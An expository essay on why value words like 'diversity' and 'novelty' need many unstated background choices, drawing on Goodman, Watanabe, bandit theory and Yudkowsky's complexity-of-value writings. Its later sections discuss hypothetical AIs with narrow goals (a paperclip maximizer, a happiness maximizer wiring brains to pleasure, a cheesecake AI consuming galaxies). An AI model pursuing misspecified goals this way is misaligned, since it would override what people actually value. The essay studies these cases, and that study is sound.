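# Hidden complexity in everyday values such as diversity and novelty

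## What "diversity" and "novelty" leave unsaid

Diversity is variety within a collection of things, and novelty is difference from what came before. People want both in many settings. Ecologists try to protect a diversity of species, patent offices grant rights only over new inventions, and readers grumble when all the books in a shop window seem the same. The two words cause little trouble in ordinary talk, but anyone who has to define them in a statute, a formula or the goal of an AI system must first settle several matters that speakers normally leave unsaid, because neither word has a definite meaning until those are settled.

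How serious this is depends on how much is missing. A few extra lines might fill the gap, though some writers on AI safety hold that no short text could.

### Two shelves of books

Two shelves hold five books each. The first has crime novels by five different authors. The second has a crime novel, a cookbook, a volume of poems, a travel book and a history of railways, all by the same author. Which shelf is more diverse?

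The first shelf has more authors, five against one, and the second has more genres, also five against one. Adding authors and genres gives each shelf a total of six, but this assumes that one more author counts exactly as much as one more genre, and nothing about the books justifies that. The tie also depends on how finely the genres are sorted. If the five crime novels are divided into a police procedural, a country-house mystery, a courtroom drama, a heist story and a piece of noir, the first shelf has five genres as well as five authors. If books are sorted only into fiction and everything else, the second shelf drops from five genres to two.

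Suppose we add a sixth book to either shelf, another crime novel by the author of the cookbook. On the first shelf, the author is new but the genre is not. On the second, neither the author nor the genre is new, though the plot may be unlike any other there. A reader who has never opened a crime novel will find the book new on either shelf, a critic who has read four hundred may not, and a librarian who already has a copy will say it isn't new. A book of random letters would differ from all ten originals by almost any measure, but hardly anyone would want it.

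A background choice is anything that someone must settle before a value word such as "diverse" or "new" can apply to a case. The shelves illustrate seven such choices.

| Background choice | The question | On the shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared | What counts as one item? | Titles, printed copies, or single poems |
| Features and their weights | Which differences matter, and how much does each count? | Authors, genres, or both at some rate of exchange |
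| Grain | How finely does each feature divide? | "Crime", or procedural, heist and noir |
| Reference set | Against which earlier or surrounding items does something count as new or different? | This shelf, the library, everything the reader has read |
| Observer | Who is comparing? | A newcomer to crime fiction, or the critic |
| Quality required | How good must an item be before its difference counts? | Whether the book of random letters gets in |
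| Purpose | What is the variety or newness for? | Stocking a holiday cottage, or studying one writer |

Once someone has made all seven choices, the question usually has a plain answer, which depends on the books. Someone who has agreed to count authors, for example, cannot rank the second shelf higher. The choices are also not independent. A biographer's purpose settles most of the other choices at once, which is partly why people who know what they are shopping for rarely notice making them.

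Engineers face the same gap when they try to build AI systems that notice when an input is unlike anything the system has handled before. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* that decades of work and thousands of papers have produced no consistent definition. Their framework lists what a researcher must specify to give "novel" a definite meaning: the part of the world that counts, what the system can observe of it, a function that scores how dissimilar two states are for the task, a threshold above which a dissimilarity matters, and a record of the states the system has met so far. The record is kept outside the system, so a state that the system met and forgot still counts as old. Each set of choices gives a different theory of novelty, and any one task has infinitely many such theories.

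Their worked example is CartPole, a toy problem where a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The program receives four numbers, for the position and speed of the cart and of the pole, but no information about gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of its own push. Plain geometric distance between two such worlds was a poor measure of novelty because it changes with the choice of units and ignores how much each quantity affects the outcome. Boult and colleagues instead scored how badly a program tuned to one world predicts what happens next in another. By that score, a world with a stronger push is novel, and its novelty increases with the strength of the push. Yet within reasonable limits, the tuned program balanced the pole in such worlds as well as it had in the original. Whether the altered world counts as novel therefore depends on whether one cares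 about predicting what happens next or keeping the pole balanced.

### Counting shared properties

A tempting way to bypass the table is to define both words by similarity. A collection is diverse when its members are not very similar, and a thing is new when it is not very similar to what came before. Both definitions then need only a similarity measure, a rule for how alike two items are, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The measure might seem to follow from the items themselves, since things are presumably alike to the extent that they share properties, and those shared properties can be counted.

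Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that this count is the same for every pair. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling and a swan are just as similar as two swans.

The quickest version treats a property as a class, meaning any group of the objects. Each class either includes or leaves out each of the *n* objects, so there are 2^*n* possible classes. A class that contains two particular objects can still include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2, so 2^(*n*−2) classes contain both. This number is the same for every pair of objects.

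Three books, a procedural P, a noir novel N and a cookbook C, can form eight classes: the empty one, three with a single book, the pairs {P, N}, {P, C} and {N, C}, and the class of all three. P and N are both in {P, N} and {P, N, C}, while P and C are both in {P, C} and {P, N, C}. The two crime novels therefore share two classes, the same number as the procedural and the cookbook. The ten books on the original shelves can form 1,024 classes, and any two books share 256 of them.

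Watanabe's own version doesn't use arbitrary collections like {P, C}, so it avoids the objection that belonging to one is not a real property of a book. It starts from descriptions such as "is a crime novel" and allows any combination of them using "and", "or" and "not". Suppose there are two authors, Marsh and Cole, and three books.

| | Crime? | By Marsh? | Both or neither of these? |
|---|---|---|---|
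| Crime novel by Marsh | yes | yes | yes |
| Crime novel by Cole | yes | no | no |
| Cookbook by Cole | no | no | yes |

On the first two columns alone, the Marsh novel and the cookbook are the odd pair because they agree on nothing. With the third column added, every pair agrees exactly once. The third column looks rigged, but a person who started with "crime" and "both or neither" as the basic features could define "by Marsh" from them, as true of a book whose answers to those two questions match. To that person, authorship would look like the rigged column. Logic alone does not determine which features came first. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups his duckling with "grue" and offers one general theorem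 to cover both.

For the full count, let *n* be the number of complete descriptions that the vocabulary allows. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson uses the example of a die, for which *n* is six: "lands one", "lands two" and so on. These combine into 2^6 = 64 descriptions, including "lands even" and "lands on one or five". Each roll satisfies 32 of them and shares 16 of those with any different roll. Another 16 fit only the first roll and 16 only the second. If resemblance is the fraction of properties in common, any two different rolls therefore resemble each other to degree 16/48, or one third, so a four is no more like a six than it is like a one.

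### Goodman against similarity

*Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Nelson Goodman, 1972) made the argument famous. Goodman calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and tries several definitions of it. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. If the number of shared properties decides, every pair is equally similar, by the count above. Goodman grants that counting only the important shared properties, or adding up their importance, is closer to the mark, but objects that importance is not fixed.

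He gives the example of luggage at an airport. A spectator may group the bags by shape, colour and make, while the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger about owner and destination. Similarly, three glasses might hold water, hydrochloric acid, and water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third. Even on a single scale, similarity can be hard to judge. Musical pitches seem alike when their frequencies are close, yet middle C can sound more like the C an octave up than like a neighbouring note.

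Goodman makes a parallel point about repetition, which bears on novelty. Someone told to "do that again" after swatting a fly may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or make the same arm movement. Two performances of a symphony count as the same work because they follow the same score, however different they sound. Whether a second experiment repeats the first depends on the theory being tested. In each case, we need a rule about what matters before we can judge whether something is the same again.

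Goodman thinks similarity has a worse problem than motion, which only needs a frame of reference. The statement that a train moves is complete once we add what it moves in relation to. But if we say that two books are similar in having the same author, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary, because the statement now means only that they have the same author. On his account, "is similar to" is little more than a blank for the speaker to fill.

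Biologists came close to testing this in practice. In the 1960s and 1970s, a school called numerical taxonomy used new computers to sort organisms by overall similarity, hoping for a classification free of theory. According to Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), the method produced far too many classifications, because different choices of summary variables gave different groups. It also needed a cut-off for how alike two organisms must be to belong together. Bacteriologists tended to pick 70 percent, while other biologists picked 90, 95 or even 99. The techniques are still useful, for instance in comparing genetic sequences, but their users still have to choose which features to compare and how finely to divide the groups.

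Psychologists who study how people judge similarity reached a compatible view. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites earlier work by Murphy and Medin, who argued that the weight a person gives to a feature changes with the context and the task, so there is no single answer to how similar two things are. Murphy and Medin concluded that similarity is at least as much a result of how people divide things into categories as a cause of it.

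### Where the weights come from

The obvious reply to the ugly duckling theorem is that nobody weights all properties equally. A reader who says that two crime novels are alike isn't counting membership of {P, C}. This reply is correct, and hardly anyone takes the theorem to show that ducklings are as similar to swans as swans are to each other. Blumson calls that conclusion barely believable and looks for the faulty premise.

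One candidate is the assumption that every description names a property. Perhaps "is a crime novel" names a real property and "is a crime novel by Marsh or else neither" does not. But it is hard to draw the line by a general rule. If we admit only the properties that something actually has, every pair still comes out one third alike. If we admit only complete descriptions, no two different things share any, so every pair comes out at zero. Blumson shows that the metaphysician David Armstrong's influential middle position, which allows properties joined by "and" but none joined by "or", also ends at zero. Any description *a* is logically equivalent to "*a*, or both *a* and *b*", so the ban on "or" excludes nearly every property and leaves each thing with only one.

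Blumson proposes keeping all the properties but giving them unequal weights. "Is red or orange" should count for more than "is yellow or purple", because red things and orange things look alike. He works out what rules such weights could obey but leaves open what they measure. On Goodman's view they measure what matters to somebody, while on the philosopher David Lewis's view they measure how natural a property is, which is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on who is looking.

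So the theorem survives the objection, but it shows only that the weights come from somewhere other than the counting. If Goodman is right, they come from people. If Lewis is right, some of them come from the world, but this is less helpful for bookshelves. Lewis's clearest examples of natural properties are the charges and masses of particles, and as Blumson remarks, those are not the respects in which ordinary objects resemble each other. A physicist's list of natural properties wouldn't settle how much a difference in author should count relative to a difference in genre. Whoever designs a measure of diversity has to choose that number, and a designer who doesn't think about it has usually given equal weight to whatever columns were already in the spreadsheet.

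### The complexity of value

If someone wrote all the choices down, the rule for the shelves might be as short as "count authors and genres, weigh them equally, and ignore gibberish." A word can therefore leave a lot unsaid even when the missing details can be stated briefly. Complexity of value is the thesis that what people value, taken as a whole, cannot be captured in a short rule or program.

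The idea of "short" in the thesis comes from computer science. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny description length, since one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

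Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who did much to popularise the thesis, applies this measure to an AI's goals. In his version, given in *Complexity of value*, an AI that had to do right by people using a fixed set of goals, without observing people any further, would need goals containing a large amount of data. An AI whose goals fit in a little code would do things its makers found unacceptable.

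His first example is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures seem to want for their own sake. Philosophers call these terminal values, as opposed to instrumental values, which people want for what they bring about. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, peace and a good name. "Adventure and novelty" appears near the end, as does an "etc." *Complexity of value*, an earlier entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, calls the "etc." the tricky part.

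A long list of values doesn't prove complexity if they all reduce to one, for example if people want freedom only because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky responds by asking what an agent that pursued only happiness would do. If it had only slight influence, it might well encourage freedom, since free people are often happier. But an agent with full control would find something that produces far more happiness for the same effort, such as brains set permanently to maximum pleasure, and would no longer promote freedom. Pursuing one value hard can therefore separate it from others that accompany it in ordinary life.

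The second claim is about each item on its own, and it matters more for words like "diversity". Yudkowsky doubts that the items have short definitions that separate their valuable forms from their worthless ones. He imagines someone explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The person objects that friendships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each of the person's answers adds something that the earlier ones didn't imply. The same exercise could be done for novelty, where the AI might naturally propose the book of random letters first.

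He also argues more generally that we should expect short definitions to fail because most long strings cannot be compressed. Of all strings 1,000 bytes long, he notes, fewer than one in 1,024 has a description of 990 bytes. (The true share is below one in 10^23, as ten bytes are eighty bits.) This argument seems weaker than the others because it concerns strings picked at random, and evolution and culture did not pick human values at random. The thought experiment about happiness is stronger support, as is the record of failed attempts to reduce all value to one principle, among which Yudkowsky counts Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce it to pleasure.

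Yudkowsky does not regard the thesis as proved, and says nobody can establish it definitively without first settling what makes a value judgement correct. The LessWrong entry concedes that a person could coherently hold that only some human values matter morally, and that these form a manageable set. Another possible objection is that a fairly short program might in principle pick out human values by re-running evolution billions of times until something like humanity appeared. Yudkowsky sets this aside because of the computing power it would take and the thinking beings it would create and discard, so his thesis concerns specifications that someone could acceptably use. A specification here is whatever gives an AI system its goal, whether a formula, a written instruction, a reward, or examples to learn from.

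The thesis also allows for short, indirect instructions, such as "find out what people want and do that". In the discussion under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a second copy of the entry, one commenter suggests that the exact degree of complexity may therefore matter little. He argues that even people who were certain they wanted only diamonds would be unwise to commit irrevocably to a written definition of "diamond" any time soon. The reply is that the degree of complexity matters a great deal if even modest requests, like painting all the cars pink, turn out to need a long specification to be carried out safely.

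Fragility of value is the further thesis that leaving out even one part of what people value could make an optimized future nearly worthless, just as getting one digit of a friend's phone number wrong means you don't reach your friend at all.

### Complex results from simple goals

A value can be simple even when pursuing it produces something complex. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and this simple criterion has produced orchids, octopuses and the immune system. Winning at Go is also a simple goal, but the programs that pursue it have grown very elaborate. A rich and varied result is therefore not evidence that anyone, or anything, valued richness or variety.

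Description length makes the point more exact. Imagine a program that lists every available option, scores each one against a goal and prints the winner. Its length is that of a description of the options, plus that of the goal, plus a fixed amount for the machinery of listing and comparing:

description length of the best option ≤ description length of the options + description length of the goal + a constant

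So if the goal and the set of options both have short descriptions, the winner has one too, however intricate it looks. The Mandelbrot set, for example, is an endlessly detailed shape that comes from a one-line formula. If the goal has a short description but the winner needs a long one, the extra bits came from the options, and so from the world. A civilization that spread across a galaxy in pursuit of one simple aim would leave traces that take a great many bits to record, but most of those bits would describe where the stars happened to be.

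This counts against the hopeful argument that a simple goal is harmless because any powerful system pursuing it would have to build starships and master fusion, and so would fill the future with complexity anyway. Such a system very likely would, but people who care about diversity want varied lives, minds and works, and seldom want intricate machinery for its own sake. The inequality does not specify which kind of complexity the options will supply.

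### Why the choices go unnoticed

People use "diverse" and "new" all day without confusion, even though the words leave so much open. Goodman explains most of this when he says that similarity is clear enough in ordinary talk, where speakers have established a frame of reference, often tacitly. People who share a language and a way of life make most of the background choices alike, so nobody has to state them, and unstated choices are hard to see.

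A second reason may be psychological. People seem to sense how good a thing is directly, as one simple quality, much as they see that it is red, without being aware of how they reached the judgment. A note on Arbital suggests that this is why the boundary between the good and the worthless versions of a thing feels so much simpler than it is.

Someone who asks a friend to bring back "something different to read" from the library does not expect last week's novel in a new typeface, a telephone directory, or a book in a language neither of them knows. All three are different, but the friend rules them out without thinking and would be puzzled by instructions to do so. A catalogue search for the item that shares the fewest subject headings with last week's loan uses only that criterion, so it could correctly return the directory.

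## Boredom: which repetitions people mind

People mind some repetitions and are content with others. Someone choosing a library book does not want last week's novel again, but would be alarmed to come home to a different front door. Boredom shows which repetitions people mind, so it is useful evidence for anyone trying to define novelty. Under a good definition, an activity should count as old in roughly the cases where people tire of it.

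Yudkowsky looked for such a definition in his January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*. He lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. The essay is part of a series on what would make life worth living for people with vast amounts of time and technology, so it concerns how boredom ought to work in the long run. Yudkowsky expects that people's actual boredom follows cruder cues, such as how predictable or tiring something feels.

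### Breathing and Super Mario

Breathing repeats the same motions for a lifetime, and the laws of physics are the same every day, yet hardly anyone wants a change from either. But they would mind playing one level of the video game *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time. Yudkowsky adds that changing the colour of the pixels slightly each time would not help. The player would still be doing the same thing over and over.

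A definition that only counts differences gets this wrong, because the recoloured level may have more changed pixels than a freshly designed one that reuses the old blue sky. On Yudkowsky's account, the fresh level is new because the player can learn something from it. He had set out this idea a month earlier in *Complex Novelty*, where an activity stays new only while it teaches the person new insights.

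He was criticizing a scene in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a character who lives as a computer program, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. His software gives him a new passion at random intervals. His earlier passions led him to write over three hundred comic operas and study the brain for sixty-seven years. Yudkowsky finds the scene horrifying. He might carve one table leg if he could learn something from it, but Peer learned nothing new from his latest one.

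Yudkowsky writes that learning is fun but uses up fun. The same Rubik's Cube can therefore be new to one person and old to another. Somebody who has never seen one can learn from it what an "operator" is (a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone) and why some positions are impossible to reach. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but the big ideas are no longer surprising. There is less to learn even from a larger cube, with four squares to a side, than there was from the first one.

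This seems to imply that clever people run out of new puzzles sooner, because they see sooner that two puzzles are alike. A person who generalised badly enough would find every table leg a new challenge. Yudkowsky replies that a chimpanzee cannot enjoy the cube at all. As a mind improves, some problems become too easy to be interesting while others become just possible, and he guesses that the gains far outweigh the losses. He does not claim to have proved that the supply of new problems is endless, and the best support he can offer is a result from the theory of computation: no single program can work out, for every program size, the longest that a program of that size can run and still stop. So there will always be some program whose behaviour is surprising, though he concedes that a person might not want to spend eternity studying such programs.

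Novelty in this sense depends on the observer and what they have already learned. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a formula for this idea. It handles recoloured pixels well, but it also wrongly classes breathing as boring, because most people stopped learning anything new from it long ago.

### Three levels

Yudkowsky therefore adds two exemptions. The first covers things that are so basic, or have so few possible variations, that nobody could avoid repeating them, provided they support other activities that are not boring. Examples are breathing, cell division and, for a mind running on a computer, switching transistors. The second covers things so general that keeping them fixed leaves an immense range of possibilities, and which are closely connected to a person's identity or values. His example is thinking. He imagines a scientist who, while discovering new laws of physics,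 gets bored with changing beliefs in response to observation and decides to believe anything said on the message board 4chan instead.

Everything else, including games, jobs, stories and conversations, lies between these levels. Yudkowsky proposes that people should seek novelty there, meaning insights they can learn but do not yet have.

He illustrates the top level with a conscious version of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. At first this player cannot see how its own mind works. It meets new opponents, reaches new positions and devises new strategies, and it is never bored. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program run. It sees that in every game it has used the same routines to score each position, sort the possible moves and extend the best one a step further. The games are as varied as before, but it now seems to have been doing the same thing all along.

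Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that if he understood intelligence, every new problem would seem like just another use of it, and the differences between problems would matter no more to him than shades of colour in a video game. He doesn't expect this to happen, because knowing roughly what the brain does differs from watching every step, and a mind that could edit itself might reasonably choose not to get bored at that level.

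The example also exposes a weakness in the proposal. Each chess game can accurately be described as a new game or as another run of the same program. Yudkowsky's rule favours the first description, but he gives no way to find the middle level without already knowing which repetitions ought to bore people. An enthusiast could say that playing *Super Mario Brothers* is part of who they are, and so belongs with thinking. To reject this, we would have to say what makes something part of a person's identity in the right way and which activities are worth supporting, so the definition of "boring" would depend on other value words that also need defining.

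### People who like repeating themselves

In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the essay described the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of rank and do not expect to learn from it.

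Another reader divided people who like games into those who can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times and those who must have the new *Final Fantasy*, a series of long adventure games. This reader said that a lot of people don't find bowling boring, though it may be boring by Yudkowsky's definition. The reader then imagined a benevolent AI handing out entertainment, which would waste resources if it gave "Final Fantasy 777" to someone who only wanted "Mario Kart 9". If lovers of ever more complex fun need ever more energy, the reader argued, it isn't obvious that everyone else should give up resources for it.

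Defenders of the essay mostly replied that the repetition was an illusion. One asked whether Hanson's contented winners eat the same food every day, or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. Any life looks the same from year to year if viewed from far enough away. Another suggested that devoted *Mario Kart* players notice more detail, and that he could rewatch *King Kong* repeatedly partly because he noticed something new each time. A footballer practising kicks is also learning, even if they would not call it that. And many people play *Mario Kart* with friends, who are less predictable than the game.

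Each of these replies is plausible on its own, but if every small detail counts as an insight, no case of enjoyable repetition can disprove the insight rule, because there will always be some detail to point to. The rule also no longer excludes the recoloured pixels, since a painter might learn something about colour from them. In a comment on *Complex Novelty*, one reader defended even the table legs this way, arguing that leg 89,402 might have something crawling in the wood, which would overturn everything Peer believed about table legs. A participant in the *King Kong* exchange said that if "novelty" is to include watching the same film over and over, perhaps we need a different word.

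If small details don't count, Hanson's objection stands, at least as a claim about people. Yudkowsky can still say that he is describing how boredom should work. The contentment of bowlers would then be no evidence against him, but he would have to give them a reason to want something else. The most promising defence came from a commenter, who suggested that people value novelty more when they think about their lives as a whole than they do from day to day. That would explain how someone can enjoy a routine and still dread it lasting for ever.

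### Means to an end

A commenter called Emile thought the two exemptions could be combined, because people may not get bored with things they do for the sake of something else. Players press the jump button in *Super Mario Brothers* thousands of times without getting bored of jumping, because it gets them somewhere. Breathing keeps people alive, and the mechanics of thought, such as retrieving a memory, serve whatever they are thinking about. Driving a car also fits, though it is neither low-level nor short of possibilities. Emile was unsure whether people don't get bored because these activities are means or because they do them without noticing, but a later commenter was confident that "activities that work towards your goal" would cover every case.

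This is simpler than Yudkowsky's scheme, but a great deal of boring activity is a means to an end. A clerk who copies invoices all day for the wages is still bored. The same later commenter half concedes this by saying that work in finance may be repetitive and dull, but people keep doing it for what the pay brings. The pay gives them a reason to stay without making the work interesting. Emile's other suggestion handles the clerk's case better, since the clerk has to attend to each invoice and nobody has to attend to each breath, but it turns the single exemption into two rules, one about purpose and one about attention.

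Exempting repetition that serves as a means to an end also leaves open which ends a person may pursue forever. Someone who replays one level of a game to raise a score has a purpose in every round. One reader of *Complex Novelty* asked whether Yudkowsky would refuse to carve even four legs for a table. Wanting a table does justify carving four legs, but the exemption doesn't specify how many tables are enough.

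People enjoy some things for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else or for what they teach. A commenter pointed out that interest in strawberries recovers if a person waits long enough, so eating them every six months may never become dull. Another replied that it might be a mistake to give a value to "eating strawberries" at all. Perhaps the value belongs to a whole history, such as strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday. This seems right, but it makes the value much harder to write down. With only three fruits, there are about 200 trillion ways to eat one a day for thirty days, too many to rank one by one. Any usable rule has to cover gaps, order and the similarity between fruits in general terms, so it again depends on the background choices about grain and features.

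### Would any capable agent get bored?

None of this would matter much to an AI designer if every intelligent agent got bored anyway. There is some reason to think every agent would, because one that always does what has worked so far will never find out what works better. AI researchers describe a trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option found so far).

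Yudkowsky accepts that every rational agent faces this trade-off but denies that it leads to human boredom. Evolution may have made people restless because restless ancestors found more food, but people now want a steady trickle of new things for its own sake, as a terminal value. He contrasts this with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It would first put a lot of effort into finding better ways to harvest materials and make paperclips. As improvements got harder to find, it would shift effort from searching to production, using the best known method over and over.

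The simplest mathematical version of the problem supports him. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered an imaginary slot machine with several levers, known as a multi-armed bandit. Each lever pays out at its own rate, which never changes and which the player doesn't know. They thought clinical trials a worthier application, with treatments for levers and a long line of patients for pulls. They proved that any strategy that does well whatever the payout rates happen to be must go on trying each inferior lever, and that over *T* steps:

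expected number of tries of an inferior lever ≥ roughly (ln *T*) / *D*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *D* measures how quickly results reveal that the lever is inferior. If the inferior lever pays with probability *p* and the best one with probability *q*, then

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The logarithm comes from weighing the chance of a mistake against the loss it would cause. Suppose the lever that looks worse is really the better one and has had a run of bad luck. The chance of such a run over *m* tries is roughly *e*^(−*Dm*), which shrinks fast as *m* grows. But a player who wrongly gives up on the lever loses a little on every later step, for a total loss proportional to *T*. The expected loss is therefore about *T* × *e*^(−*Dm*), and to keep it small the player needs *m* to be about (ln *T*)/*D*.

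For a lever that pays 50 percent of the time, next to one that pays 65 percent, 1/*D* is about 21. Rounding to 20 gives a rule of 20 ln *T* tries. The formula is exact only in the long run, so the figures for early steps are illustrative.

| Steps so far | Tries of the inferior lever | Share of all steps | Current rate of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 14% | one in 50 |
| 1 million | 276 | 0.03% | one in 50,000 |
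| 1 billion | 414 | 0.00004% | one in 50 million |

Exploration never quite ends, but each thousandfold increase in time adds only another 138 tries. The player needs more tries if the levers are harder to tell apart. With payout rates of 50 and 51 percent, the multiplier is about 5,000 instead of 20, but the share of time spent exploring still shrinks towards zero. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), researchers have since found strategies whose losses stay within a logarithmic bound at every stage, sometimes with the same constant as in the original result.

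These tries wouldn't relieve boredom either. By the millionth step, the player has already pulled the inferior lever 276 times, and pulls it again only rarely, to check that it is as bad as it seemed.

### When the options keep changing

Tim Tyler, another commenter on *In Praise of Boredom*, objected that the paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because it has run out of things to explore. An efficient agent in a large, mostly unknown territory avoids going over the same ground, and Tyler thinks boredom amounts to that behaviour. He calls boredom a universal instrumental value, meaning that it would be useful to agents with almost any goal.

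The bandit result depends on payout rates staying fixed. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that strategies designed for fixed rates fail to keep up when the best lever changes. A player who checks the other lever once in 50,000 steps, as in the table, may take a very long time to notice that it has improved.

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) compares how much reward even the best strategy must lose, relative to always knowing the best lever, when payout rates are fixed and when they change. If the rates are fixed and clearly different, the loss grows like ln *T*. If they can drift by at most a limited total amount, it grows like *T*^(2/3) in the worst case. After a million steps, ignoring constants, the losses are about 14 and 10,000. If the total drift grows in proportion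 to time, so does the loss, and the agent can never settle on one lever. These figures don't count exploratory tries, because some of the loss comes from relying on out-of-date information. But they support Tyler on one point, that a capable agent goes on exploring in a world that keeps changing.

A paperclip maximizer in a changing world would explore only to make more paperclips. It would monitor sources of steel and test new factory designs, but it would have no reason to compose a symphony. It would also drop any line of inquiry once it expected to make more paperclips by using the resources elsewhere. People want new songs even though the old ones have not got worse. This is what Yudkowsky means by calling novelty a terminal value. Enlarging the maximizer's search space would not give it that value.

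Tyler doubted that the difference matters so much. He argues that boredom is at least partly instrumental in people too, since it varies with the task and most people hardly tire of food or sex. He also sees no good reason why a civilization with purely instrumental boredom would be worthless. How different it would look from ours depends partly on how long useful things would remain to be discovered, and the bandit formulas do not determine that.

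### Curiosity without delight

Yudkowsky returned to the question with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they argue that curiosity is not a convergent trait, meaning one that agents with very different goals would all end up with. They were responding to people who expect a superintelligent AI to value discovery and variety because no mind could be intelligent without them, a hope related to Elon Musk's proposal for a curious AI that finds humanity interesting.

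Yudkowsky and Soares say that the hope depends on a false choice between delighting in discovery and never investigating anything. An agent can instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much better it could expect to do if it knew more. People's own sense of what deserves a look comes from past cases in which looking paid off. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes them very curious, a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, and the fact that their hand is still attached to their wrist not at all. An AI could learn such patterns from past cases and investigate accordingly, without enjoying it. This is a reply to the possible objection that the most useful discoveries, like treasure under an odd patch of earth, are ones nobody could have estimated in advance.

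An agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating gains nothing from also feeling pleasure in it, and might even do better without the feeling. For a long time people were satisfied with the idea that an angry Thor caused thunderstorms, and students today are often bored by the mathematics that explains lightning. The book compares adding the pleasure to giving people a pill that makes them love opening car doors. The pill would not help them buy groceries, and they might end up opening and closing the door all day.

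The page imagines an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake rather than make paperclips, and that can judge a cheesecake only by trying it. With a billion galaxies available, it might use a million years and the resources of one galaxy to sample every plausible kind, never eating the same one twice. To a visitor during that time, it would seem to value novelty as much as anyone could wish. But once further improvements were negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake and eat those until the end of time.

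The example assumes that the AI values cheesecakes by number and tastiness, that its tastes do not change, and that it has no distaste for repetition to begin with. The ending follows from these assumptions. The example shows that a mind can be intelligent without being prone to boredom, but it cannot show which minds developers will build. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a real AI to be obsessed with cheesecake, and they allow that language models might come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. They are more confident that any such drive would not match human curiosity.

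A shorter page, *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, adds that if an AI did experience boredom, it would not be bored by the same things as a human. In 2009, Yudkowsky had imagined two alien species that, like us, could truthfully say they valued novelty. One counted a slightly different shade of pixel as a real change, so it could play what we would call the same game forever without getting bored. The other was much more easily bored than us, and might look at one day in one human life and ignore the rest. We would find its civilization chaotic, because its members would never stay with a game long enough to get good at it.

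### If boredom were the one thing missing

*Value is Fragile*, written later in January 2009, gives boredom a much larger role. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values, lacking only the desire not to do the same thing over and over. If it controlled the future, it would find one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time. In similar examples, the missing part is consciousness, or the wish for a feeling of discovery to come from real discoveries. From these he concludes that value is fragile as well as complex. He claims that more than one possible "single blow" would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. He does not repeat the full defence there, which he says relies on three quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

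The example is less straightforward than it looks, because a mind that still cared about knowledge, friendship and freedom would seem to have reasons to move on from any one experience. The same five minutes repeated, for instance, is hardly a friendship. If those values are intact, they may prevent much of the repetition that boredom would. Yudkowsky could reply that they are intact only if they already include a distaste for repetition, so removing boredom properly means removing that distaste from friendship and knowledge as well. But that would remove a part of nearly everything people value, which makes the bad result less surprising.

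The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how far the examples generalise in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. He cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that they are quite specific ways for values to be slightly wrong. A value system might differ from ours in countless small ways, and three disastrous omissions are weak evidence about the others.

The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people pursue the measure itself. Suppose an AI's values are close enough to the true ones that both favour much the same options in familiar circumstances. A powerful AI would search a far larger range of options, across which the two sets of values may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, the AI's favourite option would be no better by the true values than one picked at random,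 and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. Boredom fits this pattern, since a person and a mind incapable of boredom might choose the same excellent experience for one afternoon and differ only when they have an eternity to fill. But Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why the two sets of values would favour different options.

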